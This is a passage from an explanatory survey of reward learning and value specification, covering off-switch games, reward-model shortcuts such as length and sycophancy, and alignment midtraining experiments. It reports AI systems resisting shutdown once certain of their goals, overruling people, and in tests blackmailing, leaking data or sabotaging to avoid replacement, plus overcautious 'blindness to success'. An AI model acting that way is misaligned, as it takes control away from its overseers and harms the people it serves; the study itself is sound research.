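All these methods choose from a supplied set of candidates. If the candidates for lava were 0, +5 and +10, the worst case of the short route would be 0 and the robot would drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. In their example, a robot represents each type of terrain by its colour. If every candidate is a weighted sum of red, green and blue, there may be no combination of weights that favours dirt and the target but penalises grass and lava by the right amounts.

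A missing feature can also make a robot too ready to overrule people. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot has the right model, it can do better than a robot that always obeys, because it learns what the person wants and ignores the mistaken orders. But if its model lacks a feature that matters to the person, it obeys less often than it should and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. For example, a robot that can't tell lava from dirt might treat a sensible order to avoid lava as a mistake.

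Irrelevant extra features instead make the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple. They also found that a robot that adopts whichever reward function best explains its orders should nearly always obey its first order. If it would disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it should be more obedient until someone finds the problem.

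New environments can help an agent learn about features it has not encountered. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), an agent asked about candidate rewards in batches of small grids. With a single grid, it came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. With ten grids in each batch, one question was enough, although the simulated person had to answer it separately for each grid. When each new batch introduced new features, the agent needed about 40 answers. It could ask about these features only because it could represent them from the start, so it just had to learn their weights.

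### When caution prevents useful action

Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Liampas combined questions with two cautious planning rules and found that with strong settings of either rule, the agent preferred to stay close to where it started, which he calls "blindness to success". He adds that an extremely cautious agent might even choose a harmful action if it were certain of that action's reward and uncertain about everything else. A milder penalty for uncertainty did best in his tests, though the cautious agent caught up once it had nearly identified the reward.

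An online critic of value extrapolation doubted that an agent could ever learn enough. He imagined people training an AI system in an empty room with a chessboard until it knew which rooms with chessboards they preferred. The system then goes outside, where it forms concepts that its trainers don't understand and collects more data than they can review. He argued that the task was impossible from the start, because however the system extends its values, it is acting far beyond anything it learned. Armstrong answered that an AI will be much more cautious if it knows that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part of what people care about can ruin the whole result. He said this caution changes how the extrapolation proceeds.

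The critic then asked what the cautious AI would do. If it pursued the values it knew, it might damage values it didn't know about. If it waited to learn more, there could always be another value it had missed. Armstrong's answer is a good reply to the fear that the system would act too soon, but it doesn't show that the system would achieve anything. Waiting isn't always safe either. For example, a self-driving taxi that is unsure how to handle snow can't safely stop on a motorway.

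### When the agent has no more to learn

Uncertainty about what people want can give an agent a reason to let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot designed to do what is best for a person. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

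| Probability that the plan is good | Act immediately | Wait for a person who never makes mistakes | Wait for a person who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A robot that is only 60% sure its plan is good does much better by waiting for permission, because the person will stop the bad plans. At 99%, waiting gains only 0.1 even if the person never makes mistakes, and if the person is wrong 5% of the time, the robot does better by acting without permission.

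Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain. This is sometimes desirable, since a car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Milli and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where the robot obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

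The robot may avoid being switched off even while it is uncertain, if it has information the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate doesn't always help and can make the robot defer less.

Yudkowsky and others call the loss of this incentive the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that expects to learn what people want by watching them doesn't need to let them take over. It may even resist being switched off today, because it expects to do more for them once it has finished learning.

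One defender of the uncertainty approach replied that if the agent's candidate reward functions include people's true values and it has learned correctly, it will be right about when shutdown would be a mistake. On this view, the real danger is that the true values are missing from the candidates, which is a separate problem. Christiano agreed that much depends on the candidates, but thought this was the point of the objection. Many researchers want an off switch because they doubt that anyone can specify a set of candidates from which an agent would learn the right values. If the set is wrong, the agent will still become certain eventually, and will then treat people's attempts to stop it as mistakes.

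## What human comparisons leave open in a reward model

Many different reward models would fit people's comparisons of answers equally well, but developers of language models usually fit only one. A cautious agent can instead consider several reward functions.

### From comparisons to scores

The reward model gives two answers to the same question, A and B, the scores r_A and r_B. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these into the probability that a person prefers A:

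P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 people pick A, the best-fitting scores are about 1 apart.

Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% preference probability as scores of 2 and 1, so the comparisons don't fix the zero point. People compare answers to the same question, so the scores for each question can be shifted by a different constant. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that potential shaping reduces to exactly this shift when there is only one step. The scores therefore can't show whether the best answer is any good. Two excellent answers to one question and two useless answers to another could both score 2 and 1.

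The size of the gaps between scores also matters. Developers usually train a language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from the language model's original behaviour. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different language models.

### "Better" and "longer"

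Suppose in every pair, the better answer is one unit higher in quality and 100 words longer. A reward model could give a point for each unit of quality or a point for every 100 words. Under either rule, the model predicts people will choose the better answer 73% of the time. In real data, the better answer is sometimes shorter, but a few such pairs barely affect the fit. Simplicity bias also favours the length rule, because counting words is easier than checking facts.

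The rules give different results when a system optimises the score. If a language model pads a 200-word answer to 1,200 words, its score stays the same under the quality rule but rises by ten points under the length rule. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a ten-point lead corresponds to a more than 99.99% chance that people would choose the padded answer, even if nobody has ever compared an answer of that length with another.

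Collecting more comparisons of the same kind helps little. In robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that methods using only comparisons soon stopped improving as the data grew, while a method that also used people's stated reasons kept improving.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how a solution's length affects the scores five reward models give it. They used school maths problems because padding a solution doesn't change whether it is correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct one to an average of 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length made no difference, the first two columns would match.

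| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, rewards longer answers. The other four penalise them, apparently because their developers overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

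The last column shows the effect of a simple repair. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between a reward model's internal activations for padded and short solutions, then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. The repair requires pairs of solutions that differ in length but are equally correct, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. It closed most of the gap in three of the newer models. It also removed DeBERTa's preference for length, but DeBERTa then did no better than chance because it had never learned to recognise correct solutions.

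Length is one of many shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. Fein and colleagues found that correct answers beat incorrect ones 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. They also found that when a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction from the activations didn't solve this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

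### When one shortcut replaces another

A developer who knows about the length problem can subtract points for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a small Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the language model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice results stayed the same. Training without the penalty affected neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

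Developers usually test such a repair on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on that set can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias to another feature or makes the answers worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the retrained language model will write different answers. Testing a CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end has the same problem. Testers can distinguish these outcomes if they examine the retrained model's answers and track several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to show that the repair had succeeded.

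### Methods that add other evidence

Several recent methods try to separate the factors people care about from spurious factors that accompany them. Both fit the comparisons, so the methods need other evidence or assumptions.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers so that they are better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model trains on these new pairs as well as the existing ones. Crome also attaches existing pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If a long answer and a short one about photosynthesis both appear under a question about tax, neither is relevant, so the reward model learns not to favour the long one.

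Crome assumes that the link between the listed qualities and the true reward would stay the same with different writers and labellers, while the spurious correlations might change. It improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety questions. But the language model chooses the qualities, and if it leaves out something people care about, the new pairs won't train the reward model to recognize it.

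In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) use a record of the suspected shortcut, such as the length of each answer, as the extra evidence. Their method, CARD, looks for the hidden factors behind a text that are statistically independent of this record, and bases the reward on them. They prove that CARD can recover these factors without losing any information about them, assuming that the text fully determines its hidden factors and that the spurious ones vary enough with the record. Two recorded values, such as "short" and "long", can be enough.

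The length example may not meet the independence requirement. If better answers in the data are usually longer, quality isn't independent of length, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that CARD will preserve quality. The developer would need data in which length varies independently of quality.

Another theorem by Ng and colleagues requires no record of the shortcut, but it does require several labellers whose rewards are weighted sums of hidden factors. If one labeller rewards accuracy and length, and another rewards accuracy and politeness, the factor they share is accuracy. The right factors can be recovered if every labeller uses all of them, the labellers' weights vary enough, and no spurious factor is common to all the labellers. If every labeller likes long answers, for example, length will count as something people really value.

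Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a recorded shortcut. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right" to many of the correct answers in the training data and varied how often it appeared with correct answers in the tests. CARD's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In another, the positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. CARD's worst accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. CARD was much more robust, though 60% is not far above guessing.

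In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide a reward model's internal representation of each answer into a relevant part, which determines the score, and a leftover part. An adversary tries to predict people's choices from the leftover part, and training changes the representation to make this harder. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

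The theorem requires data from several environments, such as different websites. It assumes that only the spurious factors differ between environments, that they differ enough, and that people's judgements depend on the relevant factors in the same way everywhere. The learned relevant part must also have the same distribution in every environment and be sufficient to predict the reward. Under these conditions, the learned part contains exactly the information in the true relevant factors. For instance, if answers are long on one website and short on another, a representation of length would have a different distribution on each, so the learned part can't include it. This argument doesn't exclude length if lengths are distributed identically on every site.

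However, the training procedure, CausalRM, never compares environments. If length predicts people's choices, the adversary can detect it in the leftover part, and training will then remove it from there, possibly moving it into the relevant part. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why CausalRM works as well as it does. On maths datasets it had not trained on, it picked the better answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. On new dialogue datasets, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. Its scores also varied less with length than those of two methods designed specifically to deal with length. When the researchers changed only the final answer of a maths solution from right to wrong, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 65.0%.

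### Annotators with different standards

Differences between labellers can help reveal a shortcut, but an ordinary reward model pools everyone's comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

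They prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to each alternative. The resulting ranking may not match any annotator's. Suppose a user asks about something risky, and the possible replies are full instructions, a cautious answer and a refusal. 60% of the annotators judge by usefulness and rank the replies in that order. The other 40% put safety first and prefer the cautious answer, then the refusal, then the full instructions. The Borda counts are 0.7 for the cautious answer, 0.6 for the full instructions and 0.2 for the refusal, so the trained ranking differs from both groups' rankings.

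| Reply | Preferred to full instructions | Preferred to cautious answer | Preferred to refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the cautious answer first, the full instructions second and the refusal last. Neither group ranks them that way, and 60% of annotators prefer the full instructions to the cautious answer.

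Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it gains users 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

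They also studied a real dataset in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. A model trained on the harmlessness data did so for only 3.7%, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets did so for 25.1%, so it followed neither standard consistently.

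### Recovering the spread of opinion

If two answers split the vote evenly, people may find them about equally good, or half may love the first and hate the second. The Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead give each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean r and spread s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

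where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context matters. When they judged each answer by the low end of its distribution, their best model favoured the harmful answer for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that such distributions don't preserve annotators' identities, so they can't show that the same people consistently favour one kind of answer.

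The comparisons don't fully determine these distributions either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Their solution is to add two anchor questions about each answer on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the scores an answer needs for a "yes" to each question, and q₁ and q₂ the shares of people who say "yes". If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

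s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

We can set the thresholds at 0 and 1, which fixes the zero point and the unit. Suppose 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so both the mean and the spread are 1. If 69% call another answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is again 1 but the spread is 2. People comparing the two answers directly would split evenly, which would not show that opinions about the second answer vary twice as much.

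In the experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, the anchored model scored 80.4% on RewardBench. A normal-distribution model without anchors scored 73.2%, and a Bradley-Terry model scored 71.7%. On a second benchmark, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

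Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from the judge's knowledge of what a good answer looks like. The theorem also assumes that the anchor labels reflect the same range of opinion as the comparisons, which is doubtful when a single program supplies all the anchor labels. To learn how much people's opinions vary, developers would have to ask many people both anchor questions.

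## How stated reasons change the values a language model learns from examples

When a person picks one of two answers, a reward model learns which answer was better but not why. Developers can also write down their reasons and train a language model on them. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of a model learned different values from identical examples because each had first learned a different reason for the examples.

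### The cheese experiment

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from sample conversations how an assistant should reply. Some developers also write a specification, or constitution, that describes how the model should behave, and produce sample conversations that follow it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model continues to predict text, but in computer-written documents about the specification and the reasons behind it.

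Li and colleagues used sample conversations that expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these tastes might value cheap and widely available things, or American things, or might simply like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the tastes by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on documents about affordability and another copy on documents about America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

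The tests covered subjects absent from the fine-tuning. The affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The America copy agreed with more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on the documents and general instructions, but not the cheese conversations. These copies showed the intended values less strongly, so the documents and the cheese conversations seemed to work together.

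Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and found this joint effect much less reliable. Documents in praise of America might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. To separate this from the joint effect, they calculated

T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose a model takes the pro-American side in 40% of tests with neither kind of training, 50% with the documents only, 45% with the cheese only and 71% with both. The documents add 10 percentage points without the cheese and 26 with it, so the joint effect is 16 points, or 0.16.

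| Model | Joint effect, affordability | Joint effect, America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly above zero, Gemma's effect for America is barely above zero, and the other five could be due to chance. In three models, the copy with American documents was more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues trained each copy only once and did not have all the original data and scoring code, so their results don't refute the experiment. But they show that a stated reason won't reliably steer what a model learns from examples.

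### From cheese to harmful actions

Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons could prevent harmful behaviour. In these tests, a language model handles a company's email, discovers that it may soon be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. Researchers call such behaviour agentic misalignment. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation was a single exchange with a user, quite unlike the tests.

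| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

When the examples contained no written reasoning, adding the documents also let Qwen2.5-32B do about as well with one-fortieth as many examples. This advantage may shrink with more fine-tuning, since Qwen3-32B approached zero harmful actions with or without the documents as the number of examples with written reasoning rose towards 80,000.

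To test whether the reasons mattered, the researchers compared three specifications based on the same five rules. One had only the rules, one also explained them, and one divided them into a larger set of detailed rules, making it about as long as the version with explanations. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions, so some of the benefit of explanations may come from extra detail. But explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

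### When the effect disappears

OpenAI had published much less encouraging results in March 2026. OpenAI used documents from an earlier project, *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. When about 1% of the text described AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, the models chose the harmful option in 9% of test questions instead of 45%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the benefit remained after fine-tuning.

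OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and the third on neither. Each set contained about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words). All three then went through reasoning training, which rewarded correct solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

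On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than in the earlier project. In realistic conversations, the good and bad documents usually led to similar behaviour. The copy trained on the good documents did better on a blackmail test, but the one trained on the bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In agent tasks that gave the three copies chances to cheat or secretly break rules, their average scores did not differ significantly.

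On the conversation tests, models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about any kind of misbehaviour may make misbehaviour more salient to a model, which could then learn to avoid it more quickly. Tice and colleagues had similarly found that, after fine-tuning, their model trained with extra documents about bad AI systems misbehaved less than the one trained with ordinary text. A model can therefore learn about treachery from stories about AI systems without starting to act that way.

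### Reasons inside the examples

Developers can also put the reasons in the sample conversations. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models had taken harmful actions in tests of agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

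The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to be open and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted in every example, but it more often discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

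An even more efficient set of examples contained no temptations for the AI system. Instead, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. That step may have improved more than the reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stated reasons. The earlier comparison comes closer, because the assistant made the right choice in both sets of examples.

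Anthropic also trained a model on documents about its constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from the constitution documents persisted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Google DeepMind researchers applied similar methods to the company's Gemini 3 Flash model in June 2026. They wrote a short list of desirable traits and generated training documents and conversations from it. They then tested the model in situations unlike its training, such as acting as therapist to a client who pressed it to confirm his delusions. The conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, and the documents on most of them. Using both often worked better than using conversations alone, but the team spent many weeks on documents that either had no useful effect or damaged the model's abilities.

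The conversations could also teach the wrong lesson. The researchers wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was unclear. After training on them, the model asked for clarification even when someone asked what 1 + 1 was. Each example was sensible, but every request in them was unclear, so they fitted "always ask" just as well as "ask when the request is unclear". Armstrong's happiness labels had the same flaw, since they all came from beings with brains.

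### What could explain the disagreement

The amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason OpenAI's results were worse. Anthropic's largest sets of documents were about the same size as OpenAI's, and Li and colleagues used only 41 million tokens in their agent tests. Model size does not explain much either. The Gemini study used a large commercial model and still found benefits, while documents had no effect on the smallest model Baines and colleagues tested, which had four billion parameters.

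The content of the documents may matter more. Li and colleagues and Anthropic used documents about the principles a particular model should follow, while OpenAI used fictional scenarios about other AI systems. But those scenarios explained why each system acted as it did, and Anthropic's fictional stories were effective.

The training after the documents also differed. In the cheese experiment, the models went on to see examples that the documents explained, while OpenAI's models saw no examples of safe behaviour for the documents to explain. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even when most of the later examples were general conversations. The reinforcement learning differed too. Anthropic's rewarded the harmless behaviour that its documents encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, which a model can give whatever its values are.

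Baines and colleagues studied the effect of later training directly. In their invented world, a language model assigns crews to trading voyages. It might follow a charter that rules out unqualified crews and gives priority to those with fewer voyages that year, or simply choose the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter and another on the same amount about maximising profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and profit later favoured different crews, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

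The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the two motives conflicted and the answer went against the documents. The charter copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. The models had good reason to learn from these examples, because they were the only ones that could distinguish the motives and their answers all went against the documents. The researchers instead interpret the change as a sign that the documents' effect is brittle. A few levels with the coin out of place similarly changed the behavior of the CoinRun agents.

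A more worrying result came from a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Because the examples were evenly balanced, the documents could have determined which value the model learned, but most of their effect disappeared.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of training. The researchers gave Gemma-4-26B the documents, then trained it on examples that fitted both motives. With ordinary fine-tuning, it followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a copy that had not been given the documents. With reinforcement learning, the difference was only 8 points when the model answered without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

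The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's result is therefore reinforcement learning on tasks that do not depend on the stated values. Nobody has yet varied the documents, the model and the later training in one experiment, so we can't say how much each contributes.

Conflicting examples also weakened the protection against harmful actions. In the email tests, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6% of the time after training on the documents and good examples. When 2% of the examples were bad, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a copy trained without the documents. When 20% were bad, it rose to 67%, about as high as with no safety training.

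### How training on one value changes others

Training a model on one value may change how it treats other values, even if the developer has chosen and explained that value well. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured these side effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026). They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four models, two Olmo and two Qwen, each on a single value. They then tested each copy on all 66 values. Their main comparison covers 49 trained values, because public data contained too few suitable examples of the others.

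The experiments used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned from responses that followed the value. In direct preference optimisation, which doesn't require a separate reward model, it learned from pairs of responses in which one followed the value more closely than the other. The tests described situations in which two values supported different actions, and another language model judged how well each response followed the value in question.

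Let a be a model's average score on a value before training and a′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The generalisation score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on honesty. If training it to be considerate raises this to 0.8, it has gained 0.2 of a possible 0.4, so the generalisation score is 0.5. If its honesty score instead falls to 0.45, it has lost a quarter of its original 0.6, so the generalisation score is −0.25. A generalisation score of −1 would mean that the trained model never acted honestly in the tests.

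Liu and colleagues tried to predict these scores before any of this training. One simple method compared the written descriptions of two values, assuming that values with similar descriptions would change together. Another used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each value, the researchers took the difference between the activations for responses that supported it and those for responses that opposed it. This difference gives a direction, and they measured how closely the directions for two values matched.

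The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured scores. Similarity between descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05, barely better than guessing. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method had put all the pairs of values in the right order. No similarity measure could reach 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. The estimated limit was about 0.89.

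A correlation of 0.45 leaves about four fifths of the variation in rank unexplained, so a developer could use the method to choose which side effects to test for, but not to rule any out. The result for descriptions is more immediately relevant to anyone writing a constitution, because how alike two principles sound may not show whether they will change together in training. For example, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to flatter users and give wrong answers.

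The activations were also useful for choosing groups of values. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 groups of six values, then inserted text that went against those values into the trained models' conversations. Models trained on groups with more similar activations were more likely to return to their values (correlation 0.43). Similarity between written descriptions did not significantly predict this. All of these models learned from examples, so the study doesn't show whether a stated reason could prevent a side effect.

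### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on bad examples in one area can make it give harmful answers in others, a side effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about power and society. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports had similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

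Like the cheese conversations, the insecure code fits several explanations. The assistant might write bad code only when someone asks for code, or it might want to harm people. Nobody gives the model a reason for the bad code, and it sometimes learns the second, broader explanation even though the first fits the data equally well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of this as unresolved.

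A stated reason can limit how broadly a model generalises from its training examples. The method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, and removes the instruction afterwards. If the instruction asks for insecure code, for instance, it can account for the bad code in the examples, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The method works only if the instruction has a suitable meaning. Models trained this way still give misaligned answers, though rarely, and suppressing one trait can affect how well the model learns another.

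The effect is also less universal than early experiments suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and the affected models were very large. Models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90% of task performance. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the measured rate of misalignment can also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and a single rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

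Even an affected model answers some questions much worse than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning could help predict which ones. This finding and the work of Liu and colleagues both suggest that how a lesson spreads depends partly on connections the model had already formed.

### What a good test result leaves open

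Several values can fit the same examples, and a stated reason favours one of them by identifying the feature that made the choice right. It can therefore partly serve as a normative assumption. No cheese conversation mentions trains or paintings, but a model that has learned to value affordability can apply it to both. However, the words used to state a reason can also splinter in new situations. A free app that sells its users' data might count as affordable or as very expensive, and the documents in the cheese experiment may not indicate which.

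Tests on new subjects can't fully show which value a model has learned. Cheap paintings and trains also tend to be common and unpretentious, so a model that had learned to like ordinary things would probably pass the affordability test too. A rare painting at a very low price would help distinguish the two values, but only if someone thought to include it.

Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. The two charter-trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, but only the one trained without conflicting examples usually followed it. The Gemini researchers also found that their early models could state the desired traits before they reliably acted on them. After training on constitution documents, Anthropic's models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe.

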